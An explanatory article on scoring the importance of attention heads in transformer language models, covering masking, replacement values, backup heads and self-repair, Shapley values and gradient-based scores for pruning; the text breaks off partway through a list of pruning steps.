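# Importance scores for attention heads: masking, gradients and learned gates across transformer depth

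## Attention heads, layers and the switch that turns a head off

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and today's large language models descend from that design. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one position in the text to another. A large model has thousands of heads. In 2019 researchers found that they could remove many heads from a trained model with little harm, which left open which heads matter and how to measure their importance.

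An importance score is a number used to rank a head against the others in the same model, on a given set of data. Engineers use these scores to choose which heads to remove, because a model with fewer heads takes less memory and can run faster. Researchers trying to explain how a model works use them to help decide which heads to study first.

### What a layer does

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, a token covers just under four characters of English on average. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vector had 512 entries in the base transformer of 2017 and has 4,096 in the smallest model that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes.

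The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token during training. Each layer then adds its output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer's depth is its position in the stack, with early layers near the input and late layers near the output.

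Each layer makes two additions. In a slightly simplified version of the equations that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, they are

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{out}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

Attn is the attention block, which contains the heads. FFN is a feed-forward network, which consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function between them. It handles each position separately, so in a standard transformer only the heads carry information between positions. The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling of the vectors that keeps training stable. Early transformers normalised after each block, while modern ones normalise before it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary,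 and the model converts those scores into probabilities.

### Inside one head

A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for that token. To update one position, the head computes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it can use. A high product means a good match. The head divides the products by the square root of the number of entries in a key, then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the total to give positive weights that sum to 1. For instance, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

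The division affects training. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of queries and keys are independent with variance 1, their dot product has a variance equal to the key's length. Without the division, long keys would therefore give very large products, where softmax has almost no gradient.

With the weights in hand, the head averages the values and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream. For head $h$ at position $i$,

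$$\text{Att}_h(x)_i = W_O^h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h \, W_V^h x_j,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}^h$ is the weight that position $i$ places on position $j$. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula separates two things. The queries and keys settle which positions the information comes from; the value and output matrices settle what information moves. In "the dogs near the gate bark", a head could put most of its weight for "bark" on "dogs", and what it moves might be the fact that the subject is plural.

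A single head works with far fewer numbers than the residual stream holds. Its size is usually the width of the stream divided by the number of heads, which gave 64 numbers per head in the base Transformer of 2017. Eight heads of that size take about as much computation as a single full-width head.

### The sum of heads and the mask variable

Vaswani and colleagues describe the last step of attention as concatenating the head outputs and multiplying the result by an output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one slice per head, multiplying each head's output by its slice, and adding the results. The attention output is therefore a sum with one term per head, so it is easy to remove a single head's term.

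Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did so by giving every term a multiplier:

$$\text{Attn}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h \, \text{Att}_h(x).$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads in the layer and $\xi_h$ is the mask variable of head $h$. The head works as trained when $\xi_h = 1$, contributes less at values between 0 and 1, and contributes nothing at 0. When every mask variable equals 1, the formula describes the ordinary transformer. All the scores in the following sections use this variable.

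Other groups use the same switch under other names. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) multiply each head by a "scalar gate" in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) replace a head's output with a matrix of zeros in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) apply a coefficient between 0 and 1 to every head of four Llama 3 models in *Causal Head Gating*. Some of these methods scale the head before the output matrix and some after it, but the result is the same because that matrix is linear. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) turn off six to eight heads in models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to reduce confident wrong answers.

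Setting a head's mask variable to 0 removes only that head's output. The residual stream still carries what earlier layers wrote, and the other heads in the layer still add to it. Even when all of a layer's heads are off, the stream passes to the layer's feed-forward network. To make the model smaller, an engineer has to delete the head's query, key and value matrices and its slice of the output matrix. In OPT-66B, which Bansal and colleagues studied, the heads account for 21.7 billion of the 66 billion parameters, or about 4.7 million each.

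The outputs of heads are summed, but their effects on the model's predictions generally aren't additive, because the sum passes through normalisation and a non-linear feed-forward network before later heads compute their queries, keys and values from it. Turning off an early head changes the input of everything after it. A later head may compensate for the loss, or it may become useless because it depended on the missing information. This is the main reason a head's importance is harder to measure than the size of its output.

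Two words in this literature have several meanings. "Mask" also refers to the causal mask, which stops a position from drawing on later positions, and to the hidden words that some models learn to fill in. Neither is related to $\xi_h$. "Gate" is more confusing because some recent models have a built-in gate on each head. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one version, $g_h(x) = \sigma(x W_h^g)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This gate's value varies with the text and from token to token, while a mask variable is one number per head for all inputs.

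Designers added the built-in gates to deal with a side effect of softmax. Attention weights must sum to 1, so when no token is relevant to a head, the weight still has to go somewhere, usually to the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which built-in gates cut the first token's share of all attention from 46.7 per cent to 4.8 per cent. Gating did not reproduce this reduction in the paper's own models, which had about one million parameters.

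### Kinds of attention and kinds of model

The transformer of 2017 has two stacks of layers. An encoder processes the source sentence, and a decoder produces the translation one token at a time. This gives heads three different jobs:

- In encoder self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the source sentence, and every position can draw on every other.
- In decoder self-attention they all come from the translation so far. The causal mask limits each position to itself and earlier ones.
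- In encoder-decoder attention the queries come from the decoder, while the keys and values come from the encoder's output. These heads are the only route by which the source sentence reaches the translation.

Later models kept only one of the stacks. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has only an encoder and does not write text from left to right. Its heads draw on context from both the left and the right. It learned by filling in hidden words in ordinary text, and users then train it further on a task such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

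Decoder-only models predict each next token from the tokens before it, and they have become the standard design for language models. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) released a family of these models as a rough match for GPT-3, and Llama is also decoder-only. BERT and decoder-only models have only self-attention, so findings about encoder-decoder heads in a translation model don't directly apply to them.

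The number of heads to score differs by a factor of more than a hundred:

| Model | Type | Layers | Heads per attention block | Total heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model in Michel and colleagues | Encoder-decoder | 6 + 6 | 16 | 288 |
| BERT base | Encoder-only | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| OPT-66B | Decoder-only | 64 | 72 | 4,608 |
| Llama 3 8B | Decoder-only | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Llama 3 405B | Decoder-only | 126 | 128 | 16,128 |

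The translation model has more heads than its layer count suggests because each decoder layer contains two attention blocks.

Llama uses grouped-query attention (*GQA*, 2023), in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each pair. According to *HydraHead* (2026), most modern large language models work this way. The layer's output is still the sum over all query heads (*TransMLA*, 2025), and each query head can have its own mask variable. But deleting one query head saves less than it would if each head had its own keys and values, because the shared keys and values must stay for the other three heads in the group.

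Some current models differ further from the design described above. *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, Raschka's survey of open models, describes Gemma 3, in which five of every six layers restrict each position to the most recent 1,024 tokens. The switch works unchanged in Gemma 3. Other models replace most softmax attention with linear attention, which keeps a running memory of fixed size instead of weights over all earlier tokens. Rizwan and colleagues report that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 use linear attention.

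Kimi K3 also replaces the plain running sum with Attention Residuals, in which later layers take a weighted mix of earlier outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) adopts the same scheme. The model computes the weights from the earlier outputs, so turning off a head would also change how much later layers draw on that head's layer. The head studies by Michel, Voita, Bansal, Nam and their colleagues all used models with softmax attention throughout and an ordinary residual stream, so their results may not carry over unchanged.

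### Measuring the damage

To judge whether a head matters, we need to measure how well the model performs with and without it. Four measures are common in this literature.

Loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a language model, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, averaged over tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so a loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4, equivalent in uncertainty to choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Accuracy is the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. BLEU rates translations from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences they share with human reference translations. The best model of Vaswani and colleagues scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation.

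How important a head seems can depend on the measure used. Loss responds to any shift in probability, while accuracy changes only when an answer becomes right or wrong. The Llama 3 developers found an S-shaped relation between the log-likelihood of correct answers and accuracy on a science benchmark. On the flat parts of such a curve, removing a head could raise the loss noticeably without changing accuracy. Accuracy and BLEU also change in jumps, so they have no useful derivative, and any method that needs one has to use the loss.

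### Three questions about a head

The methods in the next three sections put different questions to the same switch.

1. What happens if this head alone goes, with every other head on and no retraining? The masking score is the resulting change in loss or task performance.
2. How steeply does the loss respond to a small change in this head's mask variable? The gradient score is the average size of that slope over many examples.
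3. Does this head stay open when open heads carry a price? Here the mask variables become gates, which training adjusts under a penalty that favours closing them.

The mask variables can be treated as coordinates, with the trained model at the point where all of them equal 1. A masking score comes from changing one variable from 1 to 0, and a gradient score comes from the slope at the starting point. Gate training can change many variables at once. BERT base has 144 heads and therefore $2^{144}$ on-off settings, about $2 \times 10^{43}$, which is too many to test. Each method samples only a small part of this space, so the three can disagree about the same head without any of them being wrong.

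A toy model with three heads makes such disagreements easy to follow. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the heads' mask variables, each between 0 and 1, and let the loss be

$$L = 2 + \max(0,\; 1 - a - b) + (1 - c).$$

The 2 is the loss that remains with every head on. The middle term is zero as long as $a + b$ is at least 1, and it rises to 1 when both heads are off. Heads $a$ and $b$ are redundant in the sense that later sections use, which is that either can replace the other. Turning off one raises the loss little (here, not at all), but turning off both raises it a lot. Head $c$ is irreplaceable because nothing else in the formula can offset the term $1 - c$, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the head is turned off.

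## Scoring heads by switching them off

The masking score needs no derivatives and no training. Anyone with the model and some test data can compute it in five steps:

1. Choose the data and the measure of performance.
2. Run the intact model on the data and record the result.
3. Set one head's mask variable to 0, leaving every other head on and every weight as it was.
4. Run the model on the same data again and take the difference from step 2.
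5. Test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

The procedure then turns the head back on and repeats steps 3 to 5 for the next one. A model with $N$ heads takes $N+1$ runs, so BERT base takes 145 and Llama 3 405B takes 16,129. Researchers often use the gradient score instead, partly because it takes less compute.

The fifth step matters because most of the differences are tiny. For their translation model, Michel and colleagues used paired bootstrap resampling. This method draws sentences at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the test set, then scores the model on that sample with and without the head. Repeating this 1,000 times shows whether the difference keeps its sign or depends on a few sentences.

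The model's encoder has 96 heads, and the model scored 36.05 BLEU with all of them on. Removing one head at a time changed BLEU significantly in only 8 of the 96 cases, and in half of those BLEU rose. The largest fall was 0.53 points and the largest rise 0.24. At the significance threshold of 0.01, 96 tests would produce about one false positive even if no head mattered, so most of the eight effects are probably real. Many of the other 88 removals shifted BLEU by around 0.1, an effect too small to detect on one test set but one that could add up if many heads were removed together.

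### What to put in the head's place

Michel and colleagues replaced the head's output with zeros, but any fixed vector would also cut the head off from the text. With a replacement $r_h$, the head's term in the attention sum becomes

$$\xi_h \, \text{Att}_h(x) + (1-\xi_h)\, r_h,$$

and $r_h = 0$ gives back the original formula.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) object in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value, because later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. A head that writes the same vector for every text carries no information, yet zeroing it shifts the input of every later layer and could raise the loss a lot. Replacing its output with the mean changes nothing, so the head scores 0, which seems right.

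Using the mean requires choosing which texts to average over. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names appears twice. Averaging over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. A third option, resampling, replaces the head's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen text.

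Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm that a replacement can do. It deletes what the head conveyed about the text, which is what the score should measure. But it can also "spoof" the later layers, either by making them treat the text as a different one or by feeding them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To keep the second effect as small as possible, they choose the constant that does the least damage:

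$$r_h^* = \arg\min_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_h(x, r),\, M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $M_h(x,r)$ is the prediction with $r$ in place of head $h$'s output. No formula gives the best constant $r$, so $r$ starts at the mean and is improved by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 steps per component and stops early if the validation loss stalls.

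The score depends heavily on what replaces a component's output. Li and Janson scored the heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads, on the same name task. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeros and 33.0 per cent as much as the mean. No constant holds any information about the text, so the remaining 89 per cent of a typical zero-replacement score came from disturbing the model rather than from removing information.

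The choice of replacement value also affects how the components rank. Li and Janson compared each method with a more careful one, which replaces the component's output with its output on a matching sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zeros, 0.825 for means and 0.907 for the best constants. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that with zeros, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

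Zero is still a sensible choice for an engineer who plans to delete heads, because deleting a head has the same effect as setting its output to zero. The engineer could also keep the head's constant by adding one fixed vector to the layer's output, which takes almost no extra computation. For a researcher who wants to know what information a head carries, the mean or the best constant is the better choice, though finding the best constant requires a separate optimisation for every head.

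### Loss, accuracy and the point of comparison

Loss distinguishes between weak heads better than accuracy does. On 512 test questions, accuracy can only change in steps of about 0.2 percentage points, so many heads will tie. But accuracy and BLEU are closer to what users care about, and a head that lowers the loss without changing any answer may not be worth keeping.

A less obvious choice is whether to compare the damaged model with the correct answers or with the intact model's predictions. Li and Janson use the intact model's predictions, which suits their aim of explaining the model as it is. But the intact model matches itself perfectly, so removing a head can count as harmless or damaging but never as an improvement. The four encoder heads whose removal raised BLEU would have looked useful by this measure.

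### What to remove when heads share keys and values

It isn't obvious what counts as one head under grouped-query attention. *QK-Wanda* (2026) points out that changing a query weight affects one query head, while changing a key weight affects every query head that shares the key (four in Llama 3.1 8B).

In *Prune, Update and Trim*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026) score heads in groups, each containing one key-value head and all the query heads that use it. They measure the model's perplexity without each group in turn, then remove the groups whose absence increases it least. Measuring again after every removal would be too slow, so in each round they remove as many groups as one original layer contains, which is eight in Llama 3.1 8B.

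The alternative is to remove query heads one at a time. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) does this, and zeroes the shared keys and values only after removing the last query head in the group. It ranks heads by the size of their weights rather than by masking, but either kind of score can be used to remove single heads or whole groups. Removing half the heads this way cut the parameter count by about 8 per cent in models with shared keys and values, and by up to 16 per cent in models without them.

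Scoring groups takes 256 runs instead of 1,024 in a model like Llama 3.1 8B, and removing a group saves memory because the model no longer has to store its keys and values for earlier tokens. But you can't tell from a group's score which of its four query heads mattered, and the whole group has to stay even if only one is essential. Groups are more practical for shrinking a model, while single query heads are usually more informative for explaining one.

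### Why a score of zero does not mean an unused head

In the toy model from the previous section, the loss is $L = 2 + \max(0, 1-a-b) + (1-c)$. Switching heads off gives these results:

| Heads off | Loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| $a$ | 2 | 0 |
| $b$ | 2 | 0 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 3 | 1 |
| $c$ | 3 | 1 |

Heads $a$ and $b$ both have a masking score of 0, and head $c$ has a score of 1, yet the work that $a$ and $b$ do is just as necessary to the model as the work of $c$. A fourth head, $d$, that doesn't appear in the formula would also score 0, so the masking score can't distinguish a head with a substitute from a head that does nothing. A low score means that the head is replaceable given the rest of the model. Michel and colleagues similarly call most heads "redundant given the rest of the model".

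This makes it risky to choose which heads to prune by their masking scores. In the toy model, $a$ and $b$ have the lowest scores, which suggests that both can be removed without harm, but removing the pair raises the loss by 1. Michel and colleagues found that pruning in order of single-head performance differences did worse than pruning in order of the gradient score. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) also reports that ranking by the change in accuracy did much worse than its own method, which scores heads by attributing the model's prediction to their attention weights. Redundancy is a likely cause, though noise in such small differences probably contributed too.

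One remedy is to rescore the remaining heads after each removal. Once $a$ is removed, the score of $b$ rises from 0 to 1, which shows that removing $b$ as well would be a mistake. *Prune, Update and Trim* rescores between rounds, although two groups that can replace each other could still be removed in the same round.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-documented real case comes from the name task, in which GPT-2 small should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. They traced the answer to three "Name Mover Heads", which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. When they switched off all three, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads, which they called backup heads, then did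 most of the copying.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network at each step and so favors models that can work without any one part. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that attention layers compensated for one another even in language models trained without dropout. Dropout may encourage this compensation, but it can't be the only cause.

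Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the same heads again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three Name Movers reduced the logit difference, originally 2.57, by 0.28. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They also proved that measuring single heads in the intact model can give identical results for a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head, like $b$ and $d$ above.

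To solve this, they measure each candidate's effect twice, once with the main heads on and once with them off, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. In the toy model, with $a$ as the main head and loss as the measure, the effect of $b$ grows from 0 to 1, while $c$ stays at 1 and $d$ stays at 0, so the backup ranks first. On GPT-2 small, a known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. Ordinary single-head removal managed 60 per cent, and guessing would give 50. The main heads must be identified before the method can be used. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the backups no longer ranked highly.

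Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation in general text rather than in a narrow task about two names, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They first calculated how much a head's output directly raised the logit of the correct next token, then replaced the output and measured how far the logit fell. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

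They found such self-repair for many heads, especially in later layers, and across several model sizes and families. It was rarely complete. For the same head, it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes more than offset the original loss. Possibly 30 per cent of it came from normalisation rather than from other heads. Removing a head tends to shrink the vector in the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains, including the signals for the correct token. Replacing a head's output with zeros can change the vector's length sharply, which is another reason to be cautious with this method.

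Two studies from late 2026 disagree with the picture of idle spares waiting for a failure, or at least complicate it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were active all along. Working with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, they varied the strength of a key signal instead of just removing it. At strength $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at $-1$ it is the signal of the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component $r$ then followed a straight line:

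$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, whereas a true spare should stay flat while the signal is strong and respond only after it weakens past some point. Of those 68 slopes, 52 were negative, and Ahmad and colleagues call these components "counterweights". They push against the signal in the undamaged model, and this push disappears when the signal does, so the output falls less than expected. Nearly all this evidence comes from individual neurons and similar small units, which the researchers selected for their visible link to words for true and false. On the GPT-2 name task, however, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

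A dormant backup has a masking score near zero, while an active counterweight should have a negative score, because switching it off makes the correct answer more likely. Some of the heads whose removal raised BLEU in the translation model may be active counterweights.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit both explanations. When the researchers switched off the ten strongest name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, the rest of the network recovered 0.97 logits of the loss. Known suppressing heads contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing less, and changes in all other heads and feed-forward blocks contributed 0.51. Normalisation accounted for most of the remainder. The 0.51 may not all be backup in the strict sense, since it could include the effects of suppressing components that nobody has identified yet.

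More surprisingly, they found that larger models tended to recover less from the same damage. They removed a direct contribution of 0.5 logits from each of six Pythia models. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered all of it and ended slightly above its original score, while the largest, with 12 billion, still showed a loss of about 0.38. A second family of models, OPT, showed the same trend. On this task, then, a low masking score in a small model is weak evidence of how a larger model would respond to similar damage, and comparing raw scores across sizes is unsafe.

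### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Conditional measurement requires a guess about which heads to remove first. Shapley values avoid this by considering every possible order. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a reward among players who earn it together. Applied to heads, the value is the average damage from removing a head, taken over all orders in which one could remove all the heads:

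$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi} \big[V(A_\pi \cup \{h\}) - V(A_\pi)\big].$$

$V$ is the model's performance, $\pi$ is one order of removal, and $A_\pi$ is the set of heads still on just after $h$ goes.

Three heads can be removed in six orders. Removing $a$ leaves the loss unchanged if $b$ is still on and raises it by 1 if $b$ is already off, as it is in three of the six orders. $a$ and $b$ therefore each have a Shapley value of 0.5. Removing $c$ raises the loss by 1 in every order, so its value is 1. The three values add up to 2, which is the rise in loss when all three heads are off. The masking scores add up to only 1 because they omit the joint contribution of $a$ and $b$.

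A head's Shapley value shrinks as more heads can substitute for it. If any one of ten heads could do the same job alone, only removing the last of them would cause damage, and each would receive 0.1 of the credit. A head with a low Shapley value can therefore belong to an essential group, so scoring again during pruning is still useful.

The exact calculation needs the model's performance for all $2^N$ on-off settings, which is impossible even for BERT base. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, estimated the values from randomly chosen orders and took two shortcuts. They stopped following an order once fewer than half the heads remained, and stopped sampling a head once they were confident that it wasn't harmful. The first shortcut lowers the scores of heads that can substitute for each other, because a random order rarely removes both early. In a large model, heads like $a$ and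 $b$ would get at most about 0.25 each instead of 0.5. Even with both shortcuts, the estimates took several days on one graphics processor and about 98 times as much computation as gradient scores.

The sign of Held and Yang's score is meaningful, since a head with a negative value lowers performance on average. They tested XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another in 15 languages. Removing the four to nine heads with negative values, without retraining, raised accuracy by 1.59 points on average. Removing the same number of heads at random usually lowered it. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used the same estimates to study grammar in BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. Switching off the ten highest-scoring heads for a grammatical construction, 7 per cent of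 the total, reduced accuracy considerably.

Approximations that take less compute deserve more suspicion. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, pruned GPT-2 by a score described as a Shapley value and compared it with random pruning on school mathematics problems. Removing 20 per cent of the heads by this score raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing as many at random raised it to about 38.0. At pruning rates up to 12 per cent, random removal sometimes did better. Bouchaffra attributes this to luck in which heads the random choice kept. That is plausible, because when removing a single head usually does little harm, no ranking can do much better than chance for the first few removals.

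The score may also be at fault. It doesn't measure how the loss changes when a head is removed. It takes the position that a head attends to most, measures how much that position varies across texts, and adds half of the information that the position shares with each other head in the layer. Under the paper's own general formula, the shared information should be subtracted. Adding it raises the rank of heads that duplicate others in the layer, although these are the heads that a model can most easily spare.

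## Scoring heads by the gradient of the loss

Michel and colleagues adopted the gradient score in 2019 as a faster way to choose heads for pruning. Masking needs a separate run for every head, while one calculation can find the gradient of the loss for all of them.

### From the mask variable to the score

Take a single example $x$ and let the mask variable of head $h$ vary while every other head stays on. The loss then traces a curve over $\xi_h$. Near $\xi_h = 1$, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces this curve with its tangent line:

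$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_h) \approx \mathcal{L}(1) + (\xi_h - 1)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}.$$

Setting $\xi_h = 0$ gives an estimate of the rise in loss from removing the head:

$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(1) \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}.$$

A derivative of −0.2 therefore predicts that removal will raise the loss by 0.2. A positive derivative predicts that removal will lower it.

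The chain rule turns this derivative into quantities that the model already computes. The mask variable affects the loss only through the head's term in the attention sum, $\xi_h \, \text{Att}_h(x)$. Raising $\xi_h$ by a small amount adds a small multiple of the head's own output to that sum. The effect on the loss is the dot product of the output with the gradient of the loss at that output:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = \text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \text{Att}_h(x)}.$$

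The gradient on the right is a vector with one entry for each entry of the output, and the dot product runs over all token positions. Taking the absolute value and averaging over examples gives the gradient score:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \text{Att}_h(x)} \right|.$$

Michel and colleagues note that this is equivalent to a method that Molchanov and colleagues published in 2017 for pruning image networks.

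A large output doesn't guarantee a high score. If a head writes the vector (3, 1) and the gradient there is (0.1, −0.3), their dot product is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, which means the loss doesn't respond to small changes in the direction of the head's output.

The formula assumes that zeros replace the head's output. With another replacement $r_h$, the head's output in the dot product becomes $\text{Att}_h(x) - r_h$.

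### Why one pass scores every head

Training software finds gradients by backpropagation. A forward pass computes the loss, then a backward pass works from the loss towards the input and finds the gradient at every intermediate vector, including each layer's attention output. A layer adds its heads' outputs together, so they all have the same gradient, and scoring each head takes only one more dot product, between its output and that gradient.

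A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. Scoring all 144 heads of BERT base by gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes over the same data, while masking takes 145. For Llama 3 405B, the gradient score still takes the equivalent of about three passes, while masking takes 16,129. Bansal and colleagues used the gradient score on OPT-66B. The method needs more memory than masking because the backward pass uses intermediate results that an ordinary forward pass can discard.

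Software usually sums the gradients of all examples in a batch, so positive and negative values cancel before anyone takes the absolute value, which can distort the scores. Giving each example its own copy of the mask variables prevents cancellation between examples. Some cancellation still happens within an example, because the loss averages over tokens and a head can help with one token while hurting another.

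The score doesn't need much data. In *Entropy Meets Importance*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) pruned BERT using gradient scores computed from 1 to 1,024 examples. On the five tasks measured by accuracy, its standard deviation across sample sizes was at most 1.1 points with 30 per cent of heads removed. It reached 3.0 points on one task with half removed, so the choice of examples matters more when more heads are pruned.

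### What the absolute value does

Suppose that two heads have these derivatives on four examples:

| Head | Derivatives | Gradient score | Estimated average rise in loss from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5, −0.5, +0.1, −0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The gradient score ranks A above B, so an engineer following it would remove B first. But the same derivatives predict that removing B raises the average loss by 0.2, while removing A leaves it unchanged. If only average loss matters, taking the absolute value ranks the two heads in the wrong order.

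Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take the absolute value of the derivative, because otherwise large positive and negative contributions cancel in the average. They cancel because multiplying a head's output by $\xi_h$ has the same effect as multiplying its slice of the output matrix by $\xi_h$, and training has already adjusted that matrix to reduce the average loss. If making a head slightly stronger lowered the loss on every training example, training would have made it stronger. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the average derivative is 0 for every head, so a signed average could not rank the heads.

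In real models, signed averages are not exactly 0 because training doesn't reach an exact minimum and often penalises large weights as well, and because the scoring data may differ from the training data. The averages mostly reflect these factors. On training data, a head like A is more typical than one like B.

The gradient score is best read as measuring how strongly individual examples depend on a head, in either direction, so it can't identify harmful heads. A head with a derivative of +0.2 on every example gets the same score as B, although removing it should lower the loss. Masking scores and the Shapley values of Held and Yang keep the sign and can reveal such a head.

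### What the slope at 1 leaves out

In the toy model, the loss is $L = 2 + \max(0, 1-a-b) + (1-c)$. With every head on, $1-a-b$ equals −1, so the middle term is 0 and stays 0 when $a$ or $b$ changes slightly, which gives both heads a gradient score of 0. The loss falls by one unit for each unit of $c$, so $c$ scores 1. Masking gave the same scores, so the gradient score also misses the importance of redundant heads. Second derivatives wouldn't help, because the loss is flat in $a$ and $b$ around the starting point.

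A more common error comes from confidence. Suppose that a model chooses between two answers and that one head supplies the whole of a 6-point lead in logits for the correct one. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\xi) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-6\xi}\right).$$

With the head on, the correct answer has a probability of about 0.998 and the slope of the loss is −0.015, which predicts that switching the head off will raise the loss by 0.015. Switching it off makes the two answers equally likely and raises the loss by 0.69, about 47 times the prediction. The loss curve is almost flat where the model is confident, so examples it answers confidently add little to the score, even when the head is essential to them. Uncertain examples add a lot because the curve is steep there.

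The gradient includes the reactions of later layers if those layers react as soon as the head's output changes. The active counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found therefore affect both the gradient and the masking score, but a dormant backup head does not affect the gradient.

Choi and colleagues try to limit the error mathematically. For a set $R$ of removed heads, they give the bound

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \le \sum_{h \in R} I_h + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{h \in R} \lVert A_h \rVert^2,$$

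where $A_h$ is the head's output before the output matrix and $\beta$ measures how sharply the loss can curve as the outputs change. They argue that the second sum is usually small next to the first. The argument requires every head's gradient score to be at least some fixed multiple of the size of its output. If one head has a sizeable output and a score near 0, that multiple is also near 0 and the argument sets no useful limit. Heads of this kind come first in the pruning order.

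Their value for $\beta$ is also based on a single matrix turning the attention output directly into the model's answer, but in a deep transformer many more layers lie in between. The bound is a reasonable explanation of why low-scoring heads tend to be safe to remove, but it doesn't guarantee that they are.

### Pruning in steps

A ranking becomes a pruning method through a simple loop:

1. Score every head.
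2. Remove the lowest-scoring 10 per cent of the original number.
3. Measure the model's performance without retraining.
4. Repeat until performance falls too far.

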